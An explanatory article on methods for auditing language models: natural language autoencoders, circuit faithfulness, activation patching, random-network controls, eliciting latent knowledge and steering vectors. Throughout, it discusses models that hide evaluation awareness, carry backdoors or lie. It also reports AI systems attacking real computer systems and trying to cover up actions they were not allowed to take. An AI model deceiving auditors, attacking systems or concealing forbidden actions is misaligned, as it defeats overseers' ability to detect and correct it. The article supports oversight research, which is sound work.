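It would be easier to ask the model afterwards whether it thought it was being tested. But the question could prompt it to reconsider the whole transcript and notice clues it had overlooked, and a deceptive model could lie. The describer receives only one activation at a time, so it has less material for drawing new conclusions. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues think the describer may also report honestly when the model would not, because its training rewards it for conveying what the activation contains.

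### Confabulated details

NLA descriptions often include false statements about the text the model has read, which Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call confabulations. To study confabulations, they ran the Opus 4.6 NLA on ordinary text and had Claude Haiku 4.5 extract every claim in the descriptions that it could check against the text. Haiku 4.5 then judged whether each claim was true and how specific it was. It made some mistakes but was generally reliable.

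The NLA's claims about the theme of a text were true more often than its claims about names, quotations or other details. For one text about Korean historical records, it correctly identified the subject but also named a chronicle that did not appear in the text. Most of its false claims were likewise related to the text's real subject.

True claims also recurred across nearby tokens more often than false ones. The researchers described the activations at the last ten tokens of each text and counted how often a claim about the final token had also appeared at the earlier ones. An auditor can use recurrence as a rough filter, but the same describer writes all ten descriptions from similar activations, so it can make the same mistake each time.

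The rebuilder also provides a way to check claims in the description. If a claim reflects something in the activation, deleting it should make the reconstruction worse. On average, deleting true claims worsened the reconstruction more than deleting false ones, and deleting false but related claims worsened it more than deleting unrelated ones. The differences were too noisy to show whether any single claim was true.

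The share of false claims stayed roughly constant during training while the FVE rose, so a better reconstruction score does not indicate more accurate details. The descriptions did become more informative on tests where the researchers knew what the activations should contain, though some gains were small, such as an increase in accuracy from 83% to 86% on one classification test.

These results all concern claims about the input, which anyone can check by reading it. Auditors are usually more interested in claims about the model's processing, such as "the model suspects a test", which can't be checked against any text. *How robust are natural language autoencoders?* points out that this makes even an absurd description hard to rule out. If an NLA describes a baking recipe as being about dogs, the description is false of the recipe, but the model may still have been representing dogs.

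Because the describer is itself a large language model, it could infer from part of an activation something that the activation does not contain. A probe or a J-lens is much less able to do this because it only multiplies and adds. The describer may also miss information that is in a form it cannot put into words. A model with a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input sets off, may be unable to describe its trigger even when other methods can detect it in the activations.

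## Testing whether an explanation is true and sufficient

If an auditor reads in an NLA description that a model suspects it is being tested, she can treat this as a hypothesis about the network. She predicts how the output should change if she alters particular activations, then alters them and compares the result with her prediction. This experiment is stricter than asking whether an explanation sounds plausible, but explanations that contradict each other can pass it.

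### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

An explanation is faithful if it matches how the network computes its output, not only what it outputs. It is complete if it includes everything in the network that contributes to the behaviour it explains, and minimal if it includes nothing else. Researchers mostly apply these terms to circuits, which are subsets of a network's parts that supposedly produce a behaviour by themselves.

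Researchers can't observe faithfulness directly, so they measure a substitute. They remove everything outside the circuit and compare what remains with the full network. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, define the result as

circuit error = 1 − (share of inputs on which the circuit and the network agree)

An example from *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) shows why zero error is not enough. A network receives an input X, which is 0 or 1, and copies it to two neurons, A and B. It outputs 1 if either neuron is 1, so the output always equals X.

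| Circuit | Error | Includes everything that contributes | Every part is necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | No | Yes |
| B | 0 | No | Yes |
| A and B | 0 | Yes | No |

To test a circuit for completeness, the auditor removes the same part from the circuit and from the full network. With A gone, the circuit "A" always outputs 0, but the network still outputs X through B. *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) requires that removing any single part raise the error, and the last column uses this condition. No circuit in the table is both complete and minimal by this standard. Kevin Wang and colleagues, who tested a language-model circuit against all three criteria in 2022, were more lenient. They counted a part as necessary if removing it mattered once some other parts were also gone, and the circuit "A and B" meets that condition.

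If a model could conceal something by either of two routes, A and B, an auditor who removed only A would see no change in its behaviour. She might wrongly conclude that A had nothing to do with the concealment. Language models do contain such backup routes, and researchers call it the hydra effect when these compensate for a missing part.

### Activation patching

Removing a part shows whether the network needs it, but not what information it carries. For that, researchers use activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the model into another. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, give an example:

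1. Run the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in" and record the activation of one part.
2. Run it on "The Colosseum is in", but replace that part's activation with the recorded one.
3. Check whether the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome".

If it does, the part carries something that the model uses to work out where a landmark is. Researchers usually report the size of the effect:

patching score = metric with the patch − metric without it

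A common metric is the model's score for "Paris" minus its score for "Rome". If patching raises this difference from −3 to 1, the patching score is 4.

Lan and colleagues warn that the choice of metric can change which parts look important. Suppose an auditor measures the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome" on two prompts and gets −10 and −2. Patching part A raises the first difference by 6 and doesn't change the second, for an average increase of 3. Patching part B raises only the second difference, by 4, for an average increase of 2. Part A looks more important by this metric. But if "Paris" and "Rome" are the only possible answers, patching part A raises the probability of "Paris" by an average of about 1 percentage point, while patching part B raises it by 38. The choice of prompts matters too, because an unnatural prompt can produce activations that rarely occur in ordinary use,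 and the resulting scores can be large but mean little.

### Two ways to compute exclusive-or

Activation patching shows where information matters, but an auditor may also want to test a claim about the algorithm a network uses. Causal abstraction is a framework for testing such claims. In this framework, a simple algorithm explains a network if each of the algorithm's intermediate values corresponds to some part of the network, and changing that part has the same effect on the output as changing the value.

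Take exclusive-or, which outputs 1 if exactly one of its inputs, a and b, is 1. A network could compute it in at least two ways:

First account: (a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

Second account: (a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

| Input (a, b) | a OR b | a AND b | a AND NOT b | b AND NOT a | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
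| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Both accounts give the right output for all four inputs, so an auditor cannot tell from the outputs which one the network uses. Probes cannot distinguish them either, because a probe applied to the raw inputs can already compute "a OR b" by checking whether a + b exceeds 0.5, and "a AND NOT b" by checking whether a − b exceeds 0.5. Similar rules give the other two values. An auditor using probes could therefore find all four values in any layer that preserves the inputs, whether or not the network uses them.

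The interchange test can distinguish the two accounts. The auditor runs the network on (1, 1), records the activation that she thinks encodes "a OR b", and copies it into a run on (0, 0). Under the first account, "a OR b" becomes 1 while "a AND b" stays at 0, so the output changes to 1. Under the second account, both intermediate values are 0 in both runs, so copying either of them leaves the output at 0.

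A single match could be luck, so the auditor repeats the test for every pair of runs. With four runs to copy from and four to copy into, there are 16 pairs. The interchange intervention accuracy is the share of pairs on which the network's output matches the account's prediction. Suppose the network follows the first account and the auditor copies its "a OR b" activation. If she labels it correctly, her predictions match on all 16 pairs. If she believes the second account and labels it "a AND NOT b", they still match on 10 (62.5%), so a moderately high score is weak evidence for an account.

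Anthropic's researchers ran a test of this kind when they replaced "spider" with "ant". They had predicted a specific new answer, which a random disturbance would have been unlikely to produce.

### Contradictory explanations that pass

The interchange test distinguished the two accounts because the auditor had already chosen an activation to test. Méloux and colleagues studied what happens when researchers also have to search for the right place to test. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute exclusive-or. The network was small enough for them to check every circuit.

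They found 85 circuits with an error of zero. They then looked for ways to label the neurons in each circuit as logic gates that fitted the activations, and found an average of about 536 valid labellings per circuit, or more than 45,000 explanations in total. They also worked in the other direction, starting from two algorithms for exclusive-or and looking for neurons that could hold the intermediate values. They found 159 mappings with perfect interchange accuracy, including some for each algorithm.

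As the hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 when the search started from circuits, and from 8 to 3,700 when it started from algorithms. Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one valid mapping.

These figures may overstate the problem for auditors. Méloux and colleagues count two explanations as incompatible even if they describe the same algorithm in different neurons, and an auditor may care only about the algorithm. Networks also had fewer explanations each when they were trained to compute several logic gates at once, up to four, and a language model performs far more than four tasks. However, Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in just the last few layers of a larger network that recognises handwritten digits. They argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear at larger scales should have to show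 why.

In the network with neurons A and B, the circuits "A" and "B" are equally simple, so an auditor can't choose between them by picking the simplest explanation. More experiments can rule them out. If the auditor sets A to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit "B" predicts 0. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit "A" in the same way, so only "A and B" survives. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proves that adding experiments can never enlarge the set of explanations that fit perfectly. But in a large network, nobody knows in advance which experiments will separate the candidates. The paper recommends reporting all the surviving explanations, instead of picking one, until someone finds those experiments.

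Lan and colleagues describe a conflict of this kind, in which two peer-reviewed studies gave contradictory explanations of the same behaviour in small networks. The networks had learned a mathematical rule for combining operations such as rearrangements of five objects. A third study, by Wilson Wu and colleagues in 2025, found that both explanations were partly right. Wu and colleagues also tested whether their own explanation was sufficient by turning it into a mathematical proof of a network's minimum accuracy. The proof guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained, while the earlier explanations alone gave no useful guarantee. The test is demanding because anything an explanation leaves out weakens the guarantee, and nobody has come close to applying it to a large language model.

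### A direction that works for the wrong reason

Auditors often want to patch a single direction instead of a whole activation, which means copying only the activation's component along that direction from one run to the other. Makelov and colleagues showed that this can change the output as predicted even when the network does not normally use the direction.

Suppose an activation has two entries, and later layers use only the second. The activation is (1, 0) for the Eiffel Tower prompt and (−1, 0) for the Colosseum prompt. The first entry distinguishes the prompts but doesn't affect the answer. The second could change the answer, but it is dormant because it is 0 for both prompts.

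Now take the direction (0.71, 0.71), which combines the two entries. It gives readings of 0.71 for the Eiffel Tower and −0.71 for the Colosseum. To give the Colosseum run the Eiffel Tower's reading, the auditor adds 1.41 times the direction, or about (1, 1):

(−1, 0) + (1, 1) = (0, 1)

The second entry is now 1, and the model answers "Paris". The auditor has created a signal that neither prompt produces, so the new answer doesn't show that she has found where the model stores the landmark's location. Patching the whole activation would have exposed the mistake, because the second entry would have stayed at 0 and the model would still have answered "Rome".

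This illusion is especially likely in perceptrons. They typically have several times as many neurons as the residual stream has entries, so many patterns of neuron activity cancel out when a perceptron writes to the stream. Makelov and colleagues found an example in a task where a language model has to work out which of two named people receives something. A direction in one perceptron seemed to encode the order of the names, although earlier work had found that this perceptron contributed very little to the task. They also found a direction for the same information in the residual stream, and further tests supported that one.

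In a 2024 reply, Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, several of whom had developed the search method, argued that some intuitively good explanations would also count as illusions under this definition. According to Méloux and colleagues, Wu's group also defended such directions as useful because people can use them to predict and change what the model does.

This defence is reasonable if the aim is to control the model on similar prompts, but weaker if an auditor wants to know what the model normally does. The defence can also fail when the aim is control. If she tried to delete the location by ablating the direction, the Colosseum activation would become (−0.5, 0.5), which would push the answer towards "Paris".

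### Findings in networks that have learned nothing

In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. Under the standard analysis, parts of its brain appeared to respond to the people's emotions, because the analysis tested many small regions without correcting for the number of tests. At a 5% threshold, testing 1,000 regions with no real response would produce about 50 false findings.

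*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the same check to neural networks by running interpretability methods on networks with random weights. Probes on a random version of BERT, a language model from 2018, predicted better than chance whether a film review was positive. Even a random network gives each word its own vector, so its activations still reflect which words a text contains. A probe can learn from them that "terrible" tends to appear in negative reviews.

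Beating chance is therefore too low a bar. A better comparison trains the same probe on many random copies of the network and calculates

p = (1 + number of random copies that do at least as well) / (1 + number of random copies)

With 100 copies, p is about 0.01 if none of them matches the trained network. On the film reviews, every layer of the trained BERT beat guessing, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies. For parts of speech, such as noun or verb, only the middle layers were distinguishable from the copies. The other layers may still contain this information, because the comparison measures only what training added, and much of the information is already available from the identity of the word.

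Another experiment used a probe to predict the latitude and longitude of places from the activations of Pythia 160M, a small language model. Even before the first layer, the vectors for the place names accounted for about 45% of the variation in location. Layers with random weights reduced this to about 38%. The trained layers raised it slightly, and by the end of the network they were clearly better than the random ones. Someone who probed only the last layer would have credited the layers with geographical information that was mostly present in the initial vectors.

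SAEs fail a similar check. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared SAEs trained on Pythia models, which had 70 million to 6.9 billion weights, with SAEs trained on copies of those models with random weights. A language model labelled 100 dictionary entries from each SAE, then used each label to judge which tokens activated that entry. In the larger models, labels for the random copies often scored about as well as labels for the trained models.

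As a control, Heap and colleagues gave each token a new random vector every time it appeared. The scores fell to near chance, so the labels for the random copies had captured something real about the text, mostly the identity of its tokens. Entries in the random copies tended to activate on one or a few particular tokens at every layer, whereas entries in the trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers, as one would expect if they represented more abstract concepts.

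Some entries from trained models clearly reflect learned computation, but a high average label score cannot show whether a particular SAE has found any.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

All these tests require someone to know what the right result is. In 2021, Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu of the Alignment Research Center described a harder case, in which a network represents something that its human judges do not know. They called the problem of getting the network to report it "eliciting latent knowledge".

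The main example in "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" is an AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. The system predicts what the vault's camera will show and chooses actions that lead to good footage. A thief might steal the diamond and put a picture of it in front of the camera. People who watched the footage would think the diamond was safe, but the system's activations might represent the theft.

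To find out, developers could train a second model, a translator, on cases that people have labelled, so that it answers questions about the vault from the network's activations. But a translator could do well in training either by reporting what the network represents or by predicting what a person would believe after watching the footage and reporting that. The two methods give the same answers whenever people are right, but different answers when the footage misleads people, which is when the auditor most needs the truth.

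Training may favour a translator that predicts what people believe over an honest one that reports what the network represents. Suppose people label 1,000 cases and get 20 of them wrong. If the network represents every case correctly, the honest translator matches 980 labels, while the one that predicts human belief matches all 1,000. Human belief is then a shortcut, like the hospital's marker. More labels of the same kind won't remove it, because they would contain the same mistakes.

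Christiano, Cotra and Xu considered several remedies, such as penalising complicated or slow translators, and found a way each could fail. For example, a penalty on complexity would favour imitating a person over translating the network if the network represented the world in such a foreign way that translation was harder. They wanted a method that would work in the worst case, so their counterexamples do not show that the remedies would usually fail.

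Some experiments are more encouraging. In 2023, Alex Mallen and colleagues trained language models to give systematically wrong answers whenever the name "Bob" appeared in the prompt. They then trained probes on activations from prompts that led to truthful answers. The probes, especially those in the middle layers, could usually identify the right answer even when the model gave the wrong one. They did less well on questions harder than the ones used to train them. The probes may have worked partly because a simple probe has little capacity to imitate a person's beliefs. The researchers knew the answers to the questions, so the experiment did not test what happens when the labels are wrong.

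The problem applies to tools that translate activations into text. Activation oracles learn from questions with known answers, as in the vault example. An NLA's reconstruction loss doesn't reward agreement with human judges, which removes one source of the problem. But an NLA first learns to imitate another model's guesses, and it can confabulate.

### Whether explanations help people predict a model

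Even a true explanation is of little use to an auditor who can't work out what it implies. Researchers test whether people can do this by showing them an explanation and asking them to predict the model's output.

In 2020, Peter Hase and Mohit Bansal tested whether five kinds of explanation helped people predict the behavior of classifiers of text and of tabular data. Scores for how much each part of the input mattered helped people predict the classifier's output on tabular data, and comparisons with similar examples helped them predict how the output would change when the input changed. They found no clear benefit in the other cases. People's ratings of an explanation also did not predict whether it had helped them, so an auditor's impression that an explanation is helpful is poor evidence that it helps.

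Julien Colin and colleagues (2022) tested heat maps, which highlight the parts of an image that affected a classifier's output, on more than 1,000 people. The maps helped people understand a classifier that distinguished huskies from wolves partly by the background, but did not help with a harder set of ordinary photographs. Scores on automatic tests of faithfulness poorly predicted which maps helped people.

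In experiments published in 2021, Forough Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues showed 3,800 people models that estimated apartment prices. People predicted a model's estimates better when they could see its formula and the formula used few features. But people who could see the formula were worse at noticing when the model had made a large mistake, possibly because they had too much information to attend to.

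Julius Adebayo and colleagues (2022) trained image classifiers to rely on misleading cues and found that common explanation methods were largely ineffective at revealing a cue that people did not already suspect. In the pneumonia example, an auditor who had never thought about hospital markers might see one highlighted on an X-ray and not realise what it meant.

These studies mostly tested older methods on simple classifiers, so their results may not carry over to attribution graphs or NLA descriptions. Auditing contests test the newer tools more directly by having auditors look for a flaw planted in a language model.

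### How much understanding is enough

In his April 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for the ambitious goal of using interpretability to reliably detect most problems in a model by 2027. He expected very powerful AI within a few years and considered it unacceptable for people to be ignorant of how it works.

The next month, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind published *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*. He pointed out that the field's methods leave errors and can miss features, so finding no deception is weak evidence that none exists. He still favoured interpretability as one of several imperfect safeguards, since black-box methods are unreliable too. Wiblin later interviewed him for the 80,000 Hours podcast and summarised his view: the field's most ambitious vision is "probably dead". *Interview Neel Nanda on the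 race to read AI minds* quotes Nanda as saying that the "robust guarantees" some people want are unrealistic, because models contain too many kinds of complexity.

The difference between faithfulness and completeness helps explain his pessimism. An auditor who wants to show that a model is never deceptive needs a complete explanation, covering every backup route and every unnamed concept. She needs only a faithful explanation of one behaviour to show that a model replied in Russian because it inferred the user's first language, and she can test that explanation with a few experiments.

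In December 2025, Nanda, Engels and colleagues announced in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* that Google DeepMind's team had narrowed its goal from reverse engineering whole networks to solving specific safety problems. The team now measures progress with proxy tasks, which researchers can score today and which track a goal they cannot yet test. It tries the simplest methods first, such as prompting or probing, and develops new ones only when those fail.

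The team's leading example is Anthropic's work on evaluation awareness in Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers steered the model away from its representation of being tested, which brought back misbehaviour that the tests had stopped detecting. In the talk *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, Nanda stresses that the method was crude. The researchers subtracted activations on one kind of prompt from activations on another, and did not need to understand the mechanism. He also says that his team learned little in the first half of 2024, while it was improving how well SAEs reconstructed activations, and learned more once it asked what SAEs were good for. They turned out to be good for suggesting explanations that nobody had expected.

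Critics worry that this approach will discourage fundamental discoveries. One commenter on the announcement argued that Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world, so researchers who must show a practical payoff in advance may miss their field's most important results. Another replied that most progress comes from small improvements. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* objects more specifically that proxy tasks compare interpretability with black-box methods, which don't require the same extra work. Projects then survive by winning this comparison, whether or not they improve anyone's understanding.

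Proxy tasks still need the checks described above. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* notes that a test of usefulness can also produce false findings if it lacks a comparison with random networks or a measure of uncertainty.

Anthropic has since moved in the same direction. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (3 December 2026) wrote that the team had long aimed to understand the mechanisms of networks fully by breaking them into interpretable parts. Over the past year, it has shifted towards work that should help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that models' written reasoning is becoming less informative. Claude Mythos 5.2, for instance, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Another reason is that Claude and other systems have attacked real computer systems and tried to cover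 up actions they were not allowed to take. Investigators need to find out soon what a model was representing when it acted. The team continues to do basic research, including on how training generalises.

The ambitious programme still has supporters. In 2025, Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Reverse engineering* estimated that 100 to 200 full-time researchers were working on that approach, while *Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety, 2025* put the number working on pragmatic interpretability at 30 to 60. Cammarata now thinks the outlook is much better than he had feared. If he is right about neurons, the errors SAEs leave behind are a weaker reason for pessimism, but choosing between several explanations that fit would still be a problem.

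Targeted investigations also use methods from the ambitious programme. To check their account of the tool that returned 492, Anthropic's researchers used an attribution graph, a method that grew out of the effort to trace a model's mechanisms in full.

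## Changing behaviour by editing activations

Researchers can use the same kinds of activation edits to test an explanation or to change what a model does. Control is harder than testing because the edit has to produce the intended effect, leave the model's other behaviour mostly alone, and work on inputs that nobody tried while designing it. Whoever uses the edit also needs to know the range of strengths at which it works, since a weak edit may do nothing and a strong one can turn the output into nonsense.

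### From contrasting prompts to a steering vector

The usual way to make a steering vector is to collect pairs of texts that differ in one respect and average the differences between their activations. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, write this as

v = average over all pairs of [a(x, y₊) − a(x, y₋)]

Here x is a question, y₊ is an answer that shows the behaviour, y₋ is an answer that doesn't, and a is the activation at a chosen layer. To steer, they add a multiple of the vector while the model runs:

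h ← h + λv

The multiplier λ sets how strongly the vector pushes the model towards the behaviour, and a negative λ pushes the model away from it. Some researchers add the vector at a single token, others at every token or in every layer.

Suppose that texts about water have an average activation of (1.9, 1.5, 0.4) and other texts have an average of (0.7, −0.1, 0.4). The difference is (1.2, 1.6, 0), which is twice the "water" direction of (0.6, 0.8, 0) from the first example of steering. The third component is 0 because it averages 0.4 in both groups.

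In that example, adding three times the direction to (2, 1, 0) gave (3.8, 3.4, 0) and raised the "water" reading to 5. If the direction (1, 0, 0) measures how formal the writing is, the same edit also raises the formality reading from 2 to 3.8. This increase equals the steering strength multiplied by the overlap between the two directions (3 × 0.6 = 1.8), so a property's reading stays the same only if its direction is perpendicular to the steering vector.

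An auditor who knew the formality direction could first remove it from the steering vector, which leaves (0, 0.8, 0). Adding about 4.7 times this vector gives (2, 4.75, 0), which has a "water" reading of 5 and a formality reading of 2. This addition has length 3.75 instead of 3. She can protect only properties whose directions she knows.

Subtracting the averages also leaves in any accidental differences between the groups. Xenos, Plitsis and colleagues (2026), in *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering*, built training sets for ten concepts in which about 90% of the examples came from one of five groups of topics. The resulting vectors had a cosine similarity of 0.85 with the topic's direction, where 1 means the same direction and 0 means perpendicular. Their steering score fell by 46%, from 0.565 with balanced topics to 0.306.

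Removing the topic's direction restored the score to 0.583, but this required topic labels. The paper's own method, which doesn't need labels, compares the target concept with many other concepts and keeps only the directions along which the target's activations vary more than the others' do. It scored 0.543 on the skewed data.

### Clamping, swapping and rewriting

Adding a fixed vector changes every activation by the same amount, even where the concept is already strong. Clamping an SAE feature avoids this by setting the feature's score to a chosen value α. Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, describe the steps. They run an activation x through the SAE, record the reconstruction error, replace the feature's score z with α, decode the result and add the error back. Because the decoder only multiplies and adds, the whole procedure amounts to

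x ← x + (α − z)d

where d is the feature's direction. If α is 5, a token with a score of 2 receives three times the direction, and a token that already scores 5 receives nothing. Adding the error back prevents the SAE's imperfect reconstruction from harming the model.

Researchers can also use the J-lens to exchange one concept for another, as they did with "spider" and "ant". *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives the rule as

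h ← h + V(σ(c) − c)

V holds the directions of the two words, c is how much of each the activation contains, and σ swaps the two amounts. If an activation contains 3 units of "France" and 1 of "China", it will contain 1 unit of "France" and 3 of "China" after the edit, and the rest of the activation stays the same.

If this edit really replaces the concept, it should also change the model's answers about the country's capital, language and continent. Anthropic's researchers tried 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers. The answer that fitted the new concept ranked first in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when they doubled the edit's strength. Most failures occurred where the J-lens had shown only a weak trace of the original concept, as with number words. An auditor can measure that trace before editing, which gives some warning of where the method will fail.

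With an NLA, the researcher edits a description in ordinary language. The rebuilder turns both the original description and the edited one into activations, and the difference between them, Δ, sets the direction of steering:

h ← h + α‖h‖ Δ/‖Δ‖

At α = 0.5, the added vector is half as long as the activation itself.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited Claude Opus 4.6's activations as it completed a rhyming couplet about someone who saw a carrot "and had to grab it". At the end of the first line, the NLA's description already mentioned a rabbit. They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrots" to "cheese" in the description, then used the edited version to steer the model at that one token. When the steering was strong enough, the model stopped rhyming with "rabbit", and "mouse" and "house" became its most common endings.

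Only about half of the attempts succeeded, and some produced odd lines such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat". The choice of layer may partly explain this. Replacing the whole activation with the rebuilt one had no effect in Opus 4.6, but it reliably produced "mouse" in the older Claude Haiku 3.5. In Haiku 3.5, the researchers used an NLA for the layer where earlier work had located the planning.

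Since the edited description contained the word "mouse", the vector might simply have made that word more likely. In a second experiment that avoids this problem, the researchers asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number, but the model's instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model almost always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward. The researchers then changed "rewarded" to "penalised" in the NLA's description of one token in the formula and steered the model at that token.

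After the edit, Opus 4.6 gave odd numbers more often, and the effect was larger than with a random vector. It always answered with a number. The edit had not promoted odd numbers directly, so it must have worked by changing what the model represented about the reward. But the behaviour was fragile even before the edit, because the share of even answers depended on the size of the reward and on technical settings. The experiment also did not seem to work through Anthropic's public API.

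### Persona vectors

A persona vector is a steering vector for a character trait, such as sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that researchers can produce one automatically from a plain-language description of the trait. They use the description to obtain activations with and without the trait, average each set, and subtract one average from the other.

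Developers can use the same persona vector to monitor a model and to control it. To monitor the model, they watch for a rise in its activations along the vector. To control it, they subtract a multiple of the vector from those activations. Subtraction could suppress a trait that retraining introduced by accident, although developers can also apply persona vectors during the retraining itself. They can combine vectors for different traits by adding them. One group made ten vectors, one for each end of the scale on each of the "Big Five" personality traits that psychologists use.

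Xenos and colleagues measured how well such vectors control personality and emotion in three small open models. The table shows their results for Google's Gemma 2 9B. Each score, out of 100, is the strongest expression of the trait achieved while keeping fluency and relevance above 85%.

| Method | Big Five traits | Basic emotions |
|---|---|---|
| No steering | 60.7 | 23.2 |
| Short written instruction | 70.4 | 76.7 |
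| Difference of means | 77.2 | 78.9 |
| Difference of means with shared variation removed | 82.4 | 89.4 |

Steering beat the instruction here, though the instruction was short and generic, and a carefully written prompt might have done better. Over 20-turn conversations, the improved vectors kept both the trait and the fluency of the text at a level that eventually matched what a system prompt achieved, while other steering methods drifted.

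Using a persona vector as a monitor requires separate evidence that it detects the trait, because a vector that reliably changes a trait can still give a high reading for something else, such as a friendly tone that happened to accompany sycophancy in the examples used to build it.

### AxBench

Before 2025, researchers had mostly tested steering on a few concepts at a time and seldom compared it with simply asking the model. Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025), in *AxBench*, made that comparison for 500 concepts in two Gemma 2 models. Each steering method had to make a model work a concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to unrelated requests. A second language model then gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 for how well it included the concept, how relevant it was to the request and how fluent it was. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three:

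score = 3 / (1/concept + 1/relevance + 1/fluency)

An answer with marks of 2, 1 and 2 scores 1.5. If any mark is 0, the score is 0, so a method cannot score well just by mentioning bridges in every answer.

Wu and colleagues also tested whether each method could detect its concept in a text. They report the AUROC, which is the probability that a text with the concept gets a higher reading than a text without it. Random guessing would score 0.5.

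| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| Retraining with LoRA | – | 0.615 |
| ReFT-r1, trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| SAE feature chosen by its label | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| SAE feature chosen for detection | 0.917 | 0.157 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

Prompting was by far the best steering method, scoring nearly four times as high as the difference of means. For every method, stronger steering made the answers less relevant to the request.

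The comparison with prompting may be somewhat unfair, since developers train these models to follow instructions, as Jørgensen and Hansen point out. But it is the right comparison for someone who only wants a model to mention a bridge. An auditor often can't use a prompt. For example, telling a model that it is not being tested may well make it more suspicious.

### Why a good detector can be a poor control

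Detecting a concept and controlling it evidently require different directions. The linear probe detected concepts as well as the difference of means did, but its steering score was less than half that of the difference of means. Choosing the sparse autoencoder (SAE) feature that best detected a concept raised the detection AUROC from 0.695 to 0.917 but slightly lowered the steering score.

For example, let s be the strength of a concept and n the value of something unrelated, such as the length of the text. Suppose the network stores them together as the activation (s + n, n). To predict s, a probe should subtract the second entry from the first, so its best direction is (1, −1). The −1 is there only to cancel the length.

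Now use each direction to steer:

| Vector added | Change in the concept | Change in the length |
|---|---|---|
| (1, −1), the probe's direction | +2 | −1 |
| (1, 0), the direction along which the network writes the concept | +1 | 0 |

Editing activations along the probe's direction changes the concept, but it also changes the length that later layers read. The difference of means gives the direction (1, 0) as long as the two groups of texts have the same average length.

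Jørgensen and Hansen apply this reasoning from brain imaging research to SAEs. An SAE's encoder detects a feature and may include such corrections, while its decoder holds the direction the feature adds to the activation. They therefore treat the decoder's direction as the one that represents the feature.

A probe can also pick out a direction that later layers don't use. In the earlier example of the Eiffel Tower and the Colosseum, the first entry of the activation distinguished the two prompts perfectly but had no effect on the answer, so steering along it would do nothing.

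Subtracting an accurate probe's direction may therefore not remove the behaviour the probe detects, so an auditor can't conclude from a failed attempt at steering that the probe is wrong. ReFT-r1's results suggest that one direction can both detect and steer behaviour reasonably well if researchers train it for both.

### Later methods and their side effects

Several later methods have narrowed the gap that AxBench found between steering and prompting. Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models*, trained steering on preferences between outputs and came substantially closer to prompting's performance. When used to suppress a concept, their method also resisted jailbreaks that defeated a prompt, which is a practical reason to prefer steering even where prompting scores higher.

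Jørgensen and Hansen argue that AxBench judged SAEs by poor labels. They matched SAE features to the tags that users put on posts in 11 Stack Exchange forums, and tuned the strength of each feature separately. On several forums the features steered about as well as AxBench's LoRA baseline, but overall they steered less well than prompting. Because they tested only the 50 best matches in each forum, their result shows that an SAE contains some good controls, but an auditor may need to control a concept that has no such match. They describe feature steering as "*controlled* damage" to the model.

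By 2026, some methods could beat prompting on AxBench's score. One is A-PSR, from *Steer Like the LLM* (2026), which imitates the effect of a prompt and varies the steering strength from token to token. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) examined whether such methods had side effects that AxBench did not measure. It compared 23 methods on the same two Gemma 2 models and measured their effects on knowledge, mathematics, social bias, truthfulness and resistance to jailbreaks, among other things.

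Every activation-editing method that had a stronger effect than prompting also caused more side effects overall. In one comparison on the smaller model, A-PSR raised the score for including the concept by 1.31 points, while prompting raised it by 0.96. A-PSR also lowered the relevance score by 0.48 points, while prompting lowered it by 0.11. The overall ranking depends on how much weight each side effect gets, and editing activations did beat prompting on some individual measures.

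Weak steering sometimes improved abilities it was not meant to affect. When Yang and colleagues reversed the vector, the improvement disappeared or the ability got worse. If steering caused damage only by disturbing the model, both directions should have made the ability worse. The result better fits the example of water and formality, because a vector that overlaps with another property strengthens or weakens that property depending on the vector's sign.

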